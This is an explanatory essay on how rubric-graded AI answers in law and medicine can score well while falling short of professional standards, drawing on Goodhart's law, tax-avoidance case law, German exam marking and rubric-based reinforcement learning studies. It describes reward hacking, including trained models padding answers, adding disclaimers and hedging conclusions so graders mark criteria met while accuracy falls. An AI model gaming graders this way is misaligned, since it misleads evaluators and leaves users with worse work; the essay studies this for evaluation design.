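# How AI agents and graders satisfy rubric criteria without meeting the legal or professional standard

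## Rubrics, professional standards and Goodhart's law

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring a piece of work. Each criterion is one statement, such as "the memo gives the deadline for notice", that a grader marks as met or unmet. Schools and universities have long marked essays this way. AI developers now use rubrics for work that software cannot check against an answer key, such as legal memos, medical advice and financial models.

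A rubric stands in for a professional standard, which is what a competent lawyer, doctor or accountant would require of the work, whether or not anyone has written it down. Professionals find much of that standard hard to put into a list, so the rubric is at best a partial substitute. An answer can earn most of the points and still be work no competent professional would send to a client.

### Who writes rubrics, and who applies them

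In law and finance, practitioners write many of the rubrics. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria written by 182 of them. Each task has its own list of 10 to 30 criteria, called an instance-specific rubric. One task concerns a man in New Hampshire who filmed a police officer from his driveway and now faces a wiretapping charge. An answer earns ten points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a federal appeals decision on filming the police, and three for suggesting that the lawyer approach the prosecutor before filing a motion. It loses points for mentioning *State v. Gerring*. Other experts reviewed the criteria one by one and agreed with 93.9% of them.

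Some of these collections are now very large. The legal AI company Harvey has released a benchmark of more than 1,200 tasks with over 75,000 expert-written criteria. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes a sample task about a fictional $458 million acquisition. The AI agent must read eight material contracts and some related documents, find the provisions that a change of ownership would trigger, and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. The rubric for this memo has 57 pass/fail criteria.

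Language models write rubrics too, mostly when a developer needs thousands of them. For *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of roughly 40,000 medical and scientific questions, based on reference answers.

The grader can be a person or a language model. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys and language models both applied expert-written rubrics to 30 legal tasks. Attorneys are expensive, so a language model usually does the routine scoring, reading the answer and returning a yes or no for each criterion. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini, a cheap model, after finding that it agreed with their experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

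### Scoring models and training them

Rubric scores have two uses. One is evaluation: a benchmark reports how well various models do, and buyers and developers compare the numbers. The other is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. The model in training, known as the policy, writes several answers to the same question. A grader scores each, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. This repeats over thousands of questions. In mathematics and programming a program can supply the score, by checking the final answer or running tests; a rubric takes over where no such check exists. (Gunjal and colleagues point out that the checkable case is just a rubric with a single criterion.)

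Training models on rubrics can work well. On HealthBench, a test of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the best of Gunjal and colleagues' rubric-trained models scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a grader's overall rating from 1 to 10. Training on science rubrics also produced a smaller gain, of up to 7%, on multiple-choice science questions. Those questions are not graded with rubrics, as HealthBench is, so this gain suggests that the models learned more than how to satisfy rubrics. Most published experiments on rubric training are in medicine and science. In law, researchers have mostly used rubrics to evaluate models, and it is unclear whether the findings about training carry over.

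### How the points become a score

The usual score is a normalised weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the grader marks that criterion as met and 0 if not. The denominator is the sum of the positive weights, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and has none of the listed faults scores 1. A penalty criterion describes a fault and has a negative weight. For example, Akyürek and colleagues penalize discussing a section of the US tax code that is irrelevant to the question. An answer with enough faults can score below zero. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) clips each answer's score to between 0 and 1, while Akyürek and colleagues let single answers score below zero and clip only the average over all tasks.

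The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) handles penalties differently. It gives an answer credit for each fault it avoids, and its denominator counts positive and negative weights alike. Under a rubric with ten positive points and one two-point penalty, a blank page scores 0 with the first formula but 2/12, or about 0.17, with this one, because it commits no fault. The difference did not affect the paper's own experiments, since their data contained only positive weights. Gunjal and colleagues get a similar effect by phrasing faults positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", which a blank page also satisfies. They weight such criteria at 0.9, against 1.0 for an essential one.

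Instead of summing criterion scores, the version of Harvey's benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, reports the share of tasks on which a model met every criterion (*Announcing Harvey LAB-AA*, 2026). Summing or averaging is still the default, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), a paper on alternatives to summing.

A rubric's weights determine how much each failure lowers the score. Finance experts set the weights for *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test in which agents build financial spreadsheets. When all its criteria apply, the weights range from 0.08% of the total, for saving the file in the right format, to 10.36%, for getting the final calculation right, which the experts evidently thought mattered most. A spreadsheet whose only fault was a wrong final figure would still keep almost 90% of the score.

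### An invented example: two memos on a merger

Suppose a company is about to merge. Its most valuable supply contract has a change-of-control clause, which lets the supplier end the contract if the company's ownership changes without the supplier's consent. The company asks its lawyers whether the merger triggers the clause, and the correct answer is yes. A grader scores two memos on the question, using a rubric with five criteria worth ten points in total.

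| Criterion | Points | Memo A | Memo B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaches the correct conclusion | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Quotes the clause | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sets out the steps for obtaining consent | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gives the notice deadline | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Includes a disclaimer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **7** | **6** |

Memo A quotes the clause and concludes that the merger does not trigger it, but still explains how the company would obtain consent, and by what date, if it ever had to. Memo B quotes the clause and says that the merger triggers it, but does not explain how to obtain consent or by what date.

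A supervising partner would send Memo B back for more work. Memo A is more dangerous, because a client who relied on it would close the merger without asking for consent and could lose the contract. Yet Memo A scores higher, 7 to 6. Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench*, which presents an earlier legal benchmark with the same kind of score, interprets the score as the percentage of a lawyer-quality work product that the model has completed. On that reading, Memo A is 70% of a good memo, though it is hard to see how a client could use it.

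### Goodhart's law

A rubric score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they care about. Proxies caused problems long before AI. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern drew on a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin.

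This broad statement of the law covers several variants, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of them. In the paper's set-up, someone has a goal $G$ but can observe only a measure $M$, so they keep whatever scores above some threshold on $M$.

Random error alone is enough to produce the *regressional* variant. Suppose $M$ equals $G$ plus a random error, and a firm has a model draft a hundred memos and keeps the one with the highest rubric score. That memo is probably good, but the grader was probably also generous to it. If quality and grading error vary equally from memo to memo, and both follow a bell curve, a memo that scores four points above average is on expectation only two points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is fairly benign. In this simple model,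 the memo with the highest score still has the highest expected quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents, suggests that this variant is the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule shows how far to mark the score down.

In the *extremal* variant, the measure works over the ordinary range and fails outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A rubric might similarly count the consent steps a memo covers. Among the three-to-six-page memos that junior lawyers normally write, those that cover more steps may well be more careful. But a model pushed to cover as many steps as possible would write forty pages on every procedure in every contract, and the client could not find the answer. Nobody had seen memos like that when they decided that counting steps was a fair test of care.

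*Causal* failures come from acting on the measure directly. Careful lawyers tend both to analyze soundly and to say what they have not examined, so a disclaimer in a human memo is some evidence of sound analysis. Instructing a model to end every memo with a disclaimer raises the score by a point without making the analysis more careful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) makes the same argument about length. Informative answers are often long, so a learned scoring model may come to reward length, and selecting answers by its scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

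The *adversarial* variant requires a second party with aims of its own. Say a vendor knows that its customers' graders look for a particular conclusion but does not know which one. It could tune its product to write that the merger triggers the clause, "although on another view it may not", and a hurried grader would find the right conclusion whichever way the rubric went. Manheim and Garrabrant include the case in which the person in charge creates the conflicting aim by offering an incentive. They call this the cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story about a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. Training a policy on a rubric seems to create a similar incentive.

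Of the four variants of Goodhart's law, only the adversarial one needs an opponent. Regressional and extremal failures need only selection, and causal failures can follow from the measurer's own well-meant intervention. The law therefore applies to a firm that buys the best-scoring of ten honestly built products, and to a developer who keeps whichever version of a model scored highest. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward while moving away from the intended goal. A model can do this without intending to deceive anyone, although the term sounds like an accusation. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats the exploitation of rubrics as a kind of overfitting, in which the policy fits one particular rubric too closely, much as a statistical model can fit the quirks of its sample.

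### Where the gap between score and standard opens

Goodhart's law explains why pressure to raise a score widens the gap between the score and the standard it is meant to measure, but not where in the scoring the gap began. It could have begun in any of three places.

The rubric may be incomplete. Suppose a third memo earns all ten points while relying on a court decision that does not exist. A partner would be appalled, but no criterion covers invented cases.

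The grader may also make a mistake. A lenient grader might give the two points to a memo that says only "consent may be relevant here", even though it doesn't set out the steps for obtaining consent.

Memo A shows a different fault. Its rubric includes the correct conclusion, and the grader marked every line correctly. A came out ahead because the scoring rule let four points for lesser material outweigh the three for the client's question.

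Mahmoud and colleagues use two comparisons to separate the grader's mistakes from the effects of the rubric's design. First, they have a panel of three stronger models re-mark the same answers against the same rubrics. Only the grader changes, so any difference in the marks comes from the grader. Second, they compare strong graders that have the rubric with strong graders that see only the answers. Where the two groups prefer different answers, Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the rubric's design, and in particular to failures that the rubric leaves unspecified.

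That second comparison cannot distinguish a missing criterion from a bad method of combining criteria, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes the diagnosis for this reason. Its experiments kept the wording of medical criteria fixed and changed only how they were combined into a reward. This change recovered about a third of what the model had lost in training, as measured on a separate set of physician-written criteria, so at least some of the damage in medicine came from how the criteria were combined.

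The line between a poor rubric and a poor scoring rule is blurry. The merger rubric could be seen as badly weighted, since Memo B would lead 8 to 7 if the conclusion were worth five points. But if the rubric also had two more one-point criteria that Memo A met and Memo B did not, A would lead again, 9 to 8. This can easily happen in legal rubrics with dozens of criteria, unless the scoring rule makes the smaller points depend on the conclusion.

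## Why a professional standard cannot be fully written as criteria

Adding criteria to an incomplete rubric narrows the gap between the rubric and the professional standard but does not close it. If no criterion covers invented cases, the rubric's author can add one, and add another when the next fault turns up. Legislators and regulators have long worked this way, and lawyers have written a good deal about why the gap remains.

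### Rules and standards

In law, a speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow's (1992) economic analysis, *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when their content is set rather than by how precise they are. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court decides what a standard requires afterwards, when it considers what a particular driver did on a particular road.

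A rubric is a set of rules, because its author decides what will count before the answer exists. A profession mostly holds its members to a standard, which someone applies by judging the finished work. For example, a supervising partner reads a memo and then decides whether it is good enough, sometimes for reasons the partner could not have given before reading it.

Whoever writes a rule must think through the cases in advance, which takes a lot of work, but the rule is then easy to apply. A standard takes little work to announce and more to apply, because each court, and each person who wants to stay within the law, has to work out what it requires. Kaplow's analysis therefore implies that rules suit situations that recur often, while standards suit rare or varied ones. By the same reasoning, a rubric is worth writing for a developer who will score thousands of answers to one question, but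 there is still little reason to include a criterion for a fault that appears in one answer out of a thousand.

Rules made in advance also give the wrong result in some cases. A speed limit penalizes a driver who safely exceeds it on an empty road and permits driving at 50 in thick fog, so lawyers call it both overinclusive and underinclusive. The merger rubric's criterion "gives the notice deadline" has the same faults. A memo earns the point if it gives the deadline without mentioning that it passed last week, but not if it only tells the client to ask for consent today, whatever the deadline.

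None of this proves that a rule can never match a standard. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how detailed a legal command is from when lawmakers or courts supply the detail. Lawmakers could in principle write a speed code with entries for fog, ice and the end of the school day, and the main obstacle is the expense. Two other problems are harder to solve with money: people who know the criteria adapt to them, and experts often cannot say what they will object to until they see it.

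### Creative compliance and *Gregory v. Helvering*

In *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, two British scholars of law and regulation, used the term *creative compliance* for obeying the letter of a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. Much of their material came from British accounting, where companies kept debt out of their group accounts by borrowing through entities that narrowly missed the legal definition of a subsidiary.

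An older American tax case shows the method. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all of the United Mortgage Corporation, which owned 1,000 shares of Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United gave her the shares directly, she would owe dividend tax, which was higher than capital gains tax. But the Revenue Act of 1928 let shareholders receive shares tax-free under a "plan of reorganization". Its definition of a reorganization included a company's transfer of assets to a second company, if the first company or its shareholders controlled the second immediately afterwards.

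So on 18 September she set up a new company, Averill. Three days later United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its shares to her. On 24 September she dissolved Averill, took the Monitor shares and sold them for $133,333. She reported a capital gain of about $76,000. Averill had existed for six days and had done no other business.

The transaction met every element of the definition: one company had transferred assets to another, the first company's shareholder controlled the second, and there was a plan. The Board of Tax Appeals, which heard the case first, read the statute in much this way and found for her. It reasoned that Congress had drafted the provision in such detail that a tribunal should take it literally.

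The federal appeals court reversed that decision in 1934. Judge Learned Hand agreed that people may arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as possible, and that the transaction fitted the words of the definition. But he wrote that a sentence can mean more than its separate words, "as a melody is more than the notes". Because the statute was about business, he read "reorganization" to mean a change made in order to run a business, and Averill had no business to run. The Supreme Court upheld his ruling in 1935, calling the scheme "an elaborate and devious form of conveyance masquerading as a corporate reorganization".

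Courts later built *substance-over-form* doctrines on this case, under which they tax what people actually did rather than what the paperwork describes. These doctrines counter creative compliance by giving courts the authority to look beyond the listed requirements. A grader who marks criteria one at a time has that authority only if the rubric's author grants it.

The price is certainty. Gregory had read the statute accurately, and nothing in its text could have told her that she would lose. A company planning a genuine reorganization faces some of the same doubt. In Britain the House of Lords thought the price too high. In 1935 it let the Duke of Westminster deduct payments to his gardener because he had made them under a deed and not as wages. Lord Tomlin, borrowing a phrase from the seventeenth-century jurist Edward Coke, complained that a doctrine of substance would put "the incertain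 and crooked cord of discretion" in the place of law. (British courts have since moved some way towards the American position.)

Congress tried changing the rule instead. In 1934 it repealed the provision that Gregory had used, and companies that divided for sound business reasons lost the tax relief too. It restored the relief in 1951, but not for companies that served mainly as a "device" for distributing earnings. Courts decide after the event whether a company was such a device. In 2010 Congress turned the economic substance doctrine, which developed from *Gregory*, into a two-part statutory test. A transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose apart from tax. Congress left the courts to decide when the test applies.

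McBarnet and Whelan expected this kind of back-and-forth. People who have to comply with a broad principle ask for guidance, and that guidance accumulates until it becomes another set of rules to work around. Rubric authors face the same choice between broad principles and specific rules. A criterion such as "the advice is sound overall" would let a grader mark down a Gregory-style answer, but two graders may well disagree about what is sound.

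### What German courts require of an examiner

In Germany, failing the state law exam bars a person from the profession, so the constitutional right to choose an occupation applies. Administrative courts review the marking, and examiners may have to defend their grades there. These courts have had to spell out what fair grading of a legal answer involves.

The Federal Administrative Court held, in a decision reprinted in Landesanwaltschaft Bayern's *Prüfungsrecht* (2018), that examining is so complex that general rules largely cannot capture it. Examiners draw on experience to set their own standards for each task, and must apply them equally to every script. Courts fully review whether a legal statement is correct or defensible, which depends on the state of legal scholarship. But they let the examiner judge how persuasive an argument is, how well the answer hangs together and how much each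 strength or weakness should count.

The candidate in that case objected to being criticized for omitting points, such as whether a small football pitch is a normal thing to build in a residential area. He wanted the courts to treat whether his answer needed those points as a question of legal correctness. The court refused because scholarship can be used to determine whether a statement about football pitches is correct, but not whether this exam question required such a statement.

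Part of the standard depends on how other candidates perform. *Neubewertung schriftlicher Arbeiten der Ersten Juristischen Staatsprüfung* (2021), a judgment of Munich's administrative court (VG München), restates a 1991 Constitutional Court ruling that examiners cannot fix the pass mark rigidly without looking at average results. Someone writing a rubric before anyone has answered does not have those results.

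#### Answer latitude

The same 1991 ruling gave candidates an *Antwortspielraum*, or answer latitude. Where a question has no single right answer, both the examiner and the candidate have room for judgement. An examiner may not mark a defensible solution as wrong if the candidate has argued it consistently, with weighty reasons. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, points out that this protects the candidate's conclusion but not the mark. A defensible solution with thin arguments may still earn fewer points than a better one.

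A list drawn from one model solution easily breaks this rule. In Nagl's example, question A carries four points and step B carries six, and B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A candidate who defensibly answers no has no reason to discuss B. If the grader divides by ten, this candidate can get at most 40%. If the grader drops B and divides by four, a shorter piece of work can get full marks. Arithmetic alone can't fix this, because someone has to decide what an equally good performance on the other path would look like.

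Practising lawyers face some questions that have more than one defensible answer. American courts, for example, have disagreed about whether a company assigns its contracts when a buyer acquires it by merger and the company survives as a subsidiary. A federal court in California held in 1991 that such a merger transferred a software licence. The Delaware Court of Chancery held in 2013 that this kind of merger was not an assignment. A lawyer who followed the Delaware decision for good reasons would fail a criterion that reads "concludes that the merger is an assignment".

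This latitude applies only if the candidate sees that there is a question to discuss, and a simple criterion misses that condition as well. In VG Würzburg's *Neubewertung einer Klausur in der Ersten Juristischen Staatsprüfung* (2021), a judgment of another Bavarian court, the candidate had to advise on an unmarried couple who had separated. The man had paid €175,000 towards a house on the woman's land and wanted the money back. The candidate treated the payment as a gift. Most lawyers would say that such payments between partners are not gifts in the legal sense, but some scholars disagree, and the court accepted that theirs can be a defensible view. It still did not protect her answer, because she had assumed a gift without noticing that there was anything to discuss. Another candidate who discussed the question and reached the same conclusion could have deserved credit, but a criterion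 that checks only the conclusion would treat the two answers alike.

#### Follow-on errors

The Würzburg candidate won her case on a different point. She had also wrongly argued that the rules on business partnerships govern money claims whenever an unmarried couple separates. Later she considered whether a rule on dividing the gains of a marriage might apply by analogy. German lawyers use analogy only where the law has a gap, and she concluded that there was none because partnership law already covered the case. Her second examiner marked that down as well.

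The court held that the second examiner should not have marked the candidate down for the later step, because it followed logically from her mistaken starting point. This was a *Folgefehler*, or follow-on error, and an examiner may not count the same mistake against a candidate twice. The judges ordered a new second examiner to re-mark the paper. She had failed with an average of 3.75 on an 18-point scale, where the pass mark was 3.8. The first examiner had given this paper three points and the second had given it two. A second three would raise her average to 3.83.

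Scoring each criterion on its own has the same effect as that examiner's marking. Under the merger rubric from the invented example, a memo might wrongly conclude that the merger does not trigger the clause and, consistent with that conclusion, leave out the steps for obtaining consent and the notice deadline. It would lose six points out of ten for one mistake. Memo A made the same mistake but described the consent process anyway, and lost only three. The easiest way to protect a score under such a rubric is to write about everything, including steps that are unnecessary on the memo's own reasoning. Careful lawyers sometimes add such a fallback, and a German exam question can ask for one, but the rubric awards the points whether or not the author had a reason to include it.

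It is less obvious that a benchmark should copy the follow-on rule, which exists to be fair to a candidate whose ability the exam is supposed to measure. Consistent reasoning does not help a client who was never told to ask for consent. Double counting is a fault if the rubric measures how well a model reasons, but if it measures whether a firm can use the memo, the missing steps are a real loss. German courts also leave some room, since the examiner still decides how heavily the original mistake weighs and what remains of the steps that follow from it.

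#### Cardinal errors

Some mistakes, which lawyers and examiners call cardinal errors, should fail a piece of work whatever else it contains. The Würzburg paper came close to one. The candidate correctly found that the woman owned the house, which would have met a criterion that required only the right owner. But she reached this result by assuming that the man had first become a co-owner by helping to pay for the house. German civil law strictly separates obligations, such as a promise to pay, from the transfer of property, and students learn this early in their studies. The examiners called the error a massive failure of understanding, while the candidate's lawyer called it a small inaccuracy that did not affect the result. The court sided with the examiners and held that the right result did not make the error any less serious.

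German writers on marking recommend listing the fatal errors in advance, but such a list can be incomplete, and Nagl reports that examiners disagree about which errors are enough to fail a script. Nagl also cites an experiment by Karp and colleagues with the Polish exam for members of the public-procurement appeals board. The exam committee gave three model-written judgments between 8 and 37 points out of 100, and failed all of them for cardinal errors. A model grader that had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them 85 to 90. Three judgments are a small sample, but the two sets of scores are at least 48 points apart.

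#### Naming a provision without grasping it

In the Munich case, a candidate failed his last permitted attempt, also with an average of 3.75. One examiner had written that the candidate did not recognize section 2268 of the Civil Code, which voids a couple's joint will when they divorce, except so far as they would have wanted it to survive. The candidate replied that this was plainly untrue, because on page eight he had put the section in a heading and written underneath that the will might be void.

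The examiner explained that he had seen and underlined the heading. He had meant that the candidate did not grasp the substance of the provision, and his notes showed that the second half of the rule, on what the couple would have wanted, was missing. VG München accepted this and dismissed the claim. If the examiner had been applying a criterion such as "identifies section 2268", the candidate would have had a good argument. *Empty compliance* means meeting a criterion in form without achieving what its author intended, and an honest student under time pressure can do this as easily as someone trying to game a test.

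The Würzburg candidate made a similar argument about length. When an examiner called her treatment of partnership law too brief, she pointed out that it ran to three pages. VG Würzburg answered that page count cannot show how deeply somebody has dealt with a problem. She had not examined whether the couple ever intended to form a partnership, which was the main issue.

### Can any list of criteria be complete?

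D. Royce Sadler, an Australian scholar of assessment, argued in *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009) that preset criteria have problems that better drafting cannot fix. Experienced markers regularly see work they think is excellent score only moderately on the criteria, and work that does not impress them score well. Sadler thought markers should take this discomfort seriously. Any list is a selection from a much larger pool of qualities that could matter, and which ones do matter depends partly on the work being marked. Markers can add a missing quality to the list, but another may matter in the next piece of work. The criteria also overlap, and applying words such as "coherent" takes the judgement that the list was supposed to replace. Sadler proposed that markers first judge the work as a whole, then give reasons using the criteria relevant to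 that work.

Yang and colleagues raise the same concern about legal work, where experienced evaluators recognize qualities they find difficult to list. They also mention halo effects, in which a grader's overall impression influences the marks for individual criteria. If this happens often, rubric scores already include some unrecorded holistic judgement.

Sadler's argument shows that a list of criteria can always miss something, but not that it usually misses something important. How much it misses probably depends on the task. If an agent must find every change-of-control clause in eight contracts, a careful lawyer can write a nearly complete list of correct findings. Advice on whether to settle a lawsuit is much harder to reduce to a list, because its quality depends mostly on how the lawyer weighs different considerations against each other.

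Harry Torrance's *Assessment as Learning?* (2007) draws on research in English colleges and workplace training to examine how explicit criteria affect students over 16. Tutors broke the criteria down, coached students towards them and commented on drafts, so students knew exactly what they had to produce. This help was meant to get more students through, and by the colleges' own measures it succeeded. Torrance worried that "criteria compliance" was coming to replace learning. The tutors were making expectations clear, as good teachers are told to do, and no one was cheating. The research was largely qualitative, so it did not measure how much less the students learned than they would have under vaguer criteria.

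### The case for explicit criteria

Defenders of rubrics can fairly reply that markers apply unwritten standards unevenly. Nagl describes a German study in which 15 or 16 markers each graded the same 15 practice exam papers using a model solution but no point scheme. The highest and lowest grades for a paper differed by an average of 6.47 points on the 18-point scale. In another German study, the spread was 5.25 points among markers without a point scheme and 2.94 among those with one. A British project found that law marking stayed inconsistent despite shared criteria when markers did not also meet to compare their decisions. Still, a student whose grade can vary by six points depending on the marker has a stronger complaint than Sadler's markers, who felt a vague discomfort.

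Explicit criteria also help people to contest a grade. The Federal Administrative Court's *Überdenkensverfahren bei mündlichen berufsbezogenen Abschlussprüfungen* (2019), a ruling on oral exams, explains that candidates can raise specific objections only if they have written reasons for the grade, and that the examiners must then reconsider it. In the Würzburg case, for example, the second examiner at first justified the lower mark in a single sentence about serious defects in the first part of the paper. The double counting came to light only when he had to give a more detailed explanation. The candidate also objected that the first examiner had criticized her for being brief, even though, under his own written expectations, a good answer would reject one claim "fairly briskly".

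Still, markers can give reasons for a grade without preset criteria. Sadler's markers would do so after reading the work. According to Nagl, German law similarly requires examiners to give candidates the essential reasons for a grade, but not to justify every point. It also allows them to depart from a point scheme, which is an aid and not a binding rule. So it seems people can contest grades without a fixed list of criteria. Consistency is harder to achieve without one, especially for a developer who needs the same standard applied to a hundred thousand answers by a model grader that nobody will question.

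### Eight minutes: targets in English health care

Professionals with years of training and a strong ethic of service also learn to meet a measure without serving its purpose. The English health service is one of the best-documented cases. From 2001, the government published annual ratings of zero to three stars for health-service organizations, based largely on whether they met targets. Managers of poorly rated organizations risked losing their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

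One target required ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before the ratings, some services managed only about 40%. By 2003 even the worst were close to 70%. Some of this improvement was surely real, but Bevan and Hood reported that inspectors had found "corrected" response times in about a third of ambulance services, which had changed records so that late arrivals fell inside the limit. In some services, many recorded times were just under eight minutes and far fewer were just over. Services also helped decide which calls counted as life-threatening, and the proportion ranged from under 10% of emergency calls to more than 50%.

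The target was meant to save people whose hearts had stopped or who could not breathe, but it measured only whether the ambulance arrived within eight minutes, regardless of whether the patient lived. An ambulance with an accurately recorded time of seven minutes and fifty-nine seconds met the target even if the patient died.

Another target limited patients' time in emergency departments to four hours. The share who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Because the clock started only when patients came through the door, some hospitals kept them waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them in time, according to Bevan and Hood. An ambulance parked outside a hospital cannot answer an emergency call, so this tactic could delay help for the patients the other target was supposed to protect.

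Researchers disagree about how common such tactics were. Bevan and Hood stressed that nobody had audited the figures systematically, so they could not say how much of the reported improvement was real. In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (2009), Steven Kelman and John Friedman checked hospital data for signs that hospitals had shortened emergency waits at the expense of other care. They found large reductions in waiting and no evidence of the harmful side effects they tested for. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye found more mixed results in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018). They estimated that the four-hour target cut affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and their mortality by 14%. It also distorted medical decisions, as doctors ordered more tests and admitted patients they would otherwise have sent home.

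## What rubrics leave out, and how answers get worse while scores rise

The required contents of a piece of work are the easiest part of a professional standard to write down. A lawyer marking the invented merger memo could list them in a few minutes, but might spend a week listing possible mistakes and still miss the one the memo makes. The memo might quote an old version of the contract, apply the wrong state's law, or put the answer on page nine, where the client never reaches it. Even if every sentence is true, the memo might leave the client wrongly thinking that consent is a formality.

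An answer meets a *presence criterion* by including something, such as the notice deadline. An *absence criterion* requires the grader to check that a statement is true or that the answer lacks some fault, such as reliance on an overruled case. A model can usually improve its chances on presence criteria by writing more, but each extra sentence is another chance to fail an absence criterion.

Rubric writers who work from a reference answer, as the models in Gunjal and colleagues' project did, probably lean towards presence criteria, because a good reference answer shows what to include but contains none of the mistakes that a criterion would have to rule out. A writer can try to cover every error at once with a criterion such as "contains no false statements", but the grader then has to check every claim in the answer, which is much harder than finding a deadline. The grader can also only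 mark the criterion as met or unmet, so an answer with ten false statements scores the same on it as an answer with one.

### A small model trained on rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the effect of this imbalance in training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on questions from existing datasets, about 12,500 in medicine and 19,800 in science, and held out others for testing. Each question had its own rubric from RubricHub, a public collection written by language models. The model went through the questions five times and wrote 16 answers to each question every time, so a medical run required grading about a million answers.

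At that volume, developers are tempted to use a cheap grader, so the researchers ran each subject once with a weak grader and once with a strong one. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both.

The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, three leading models from different companies, and was not used in training. To check it, Mahmoud and colleagues compared its marks with those of medical and science experts, on about 3,200 criterion marks in each field. Each panel member scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on a measure that counts passes and fails equally, which is about how closely human graders agree with one another. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training grader, scored 80, so by the experts' marks the panel was no better at applying a rubric.

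Under the weak grader, much of the apparent progress came from marking errors. The strong-grader runs reveal more about the rubrics themselves, because there the panel's marks stayed close to the training grader's. (The paper also derives a signal for when to stop training from the policy's own word probabilities.)

The panel compared answers to 500 medical questions from the model trained under the strong grader and from the untrained model. When the graders had the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. Taking the panel's majority vote and excluding ties leaves 432 questions. On 304 of these, the panel preferred the trained model when graders had the rubric and the untrained model when they didn't, while the reverse happened on eight.

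The rubric-free graders also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91, from 5.71 to 2.80. Safety barely changed, and the overall rating fell from 4.91 to 3.89. A 5 for factual correctness meant one or two false claims and a 3 meant three or four, so the trained model made roughly one more false claim per answer. Its answers also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

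The untrained model did better than the trained one in all four runs. A strong grader more than halved the fall in overall quality in medicine and cut it from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science. Even so, the trained science model won only 37.6% of its rubric-free comparisons.

The reversal was weaker on HealthBench, the clinical test with rubrics written by physicians. Rubric-free graders preferred the untrained model on about 57% of the questions that did not end in a tie, and its lead in overall quality was only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues connect this with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which could explain why graders using those rubrics favored the trained model less. But the rubric-free graders never saw the rubrics and the model had not trained on HealthBench, so the rubrics can't explain why these graders judged the trained model's answers less harshly. A likelier reason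 is that the trained model's answers had grown by a factor of only 1.7 on HealthBench, against 2.8 on the original questions.

### Where the points were

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from the medical rubrics. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, absence criteria carried 8.6%, and criteria that fit neither group carried the rest. On HealthBench, which has many penalty criteria, the presence and absence shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. The breakdown for the medical run with the strong grader was as follows:

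| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Follows a style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
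| Is correct when checked | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids a particular fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

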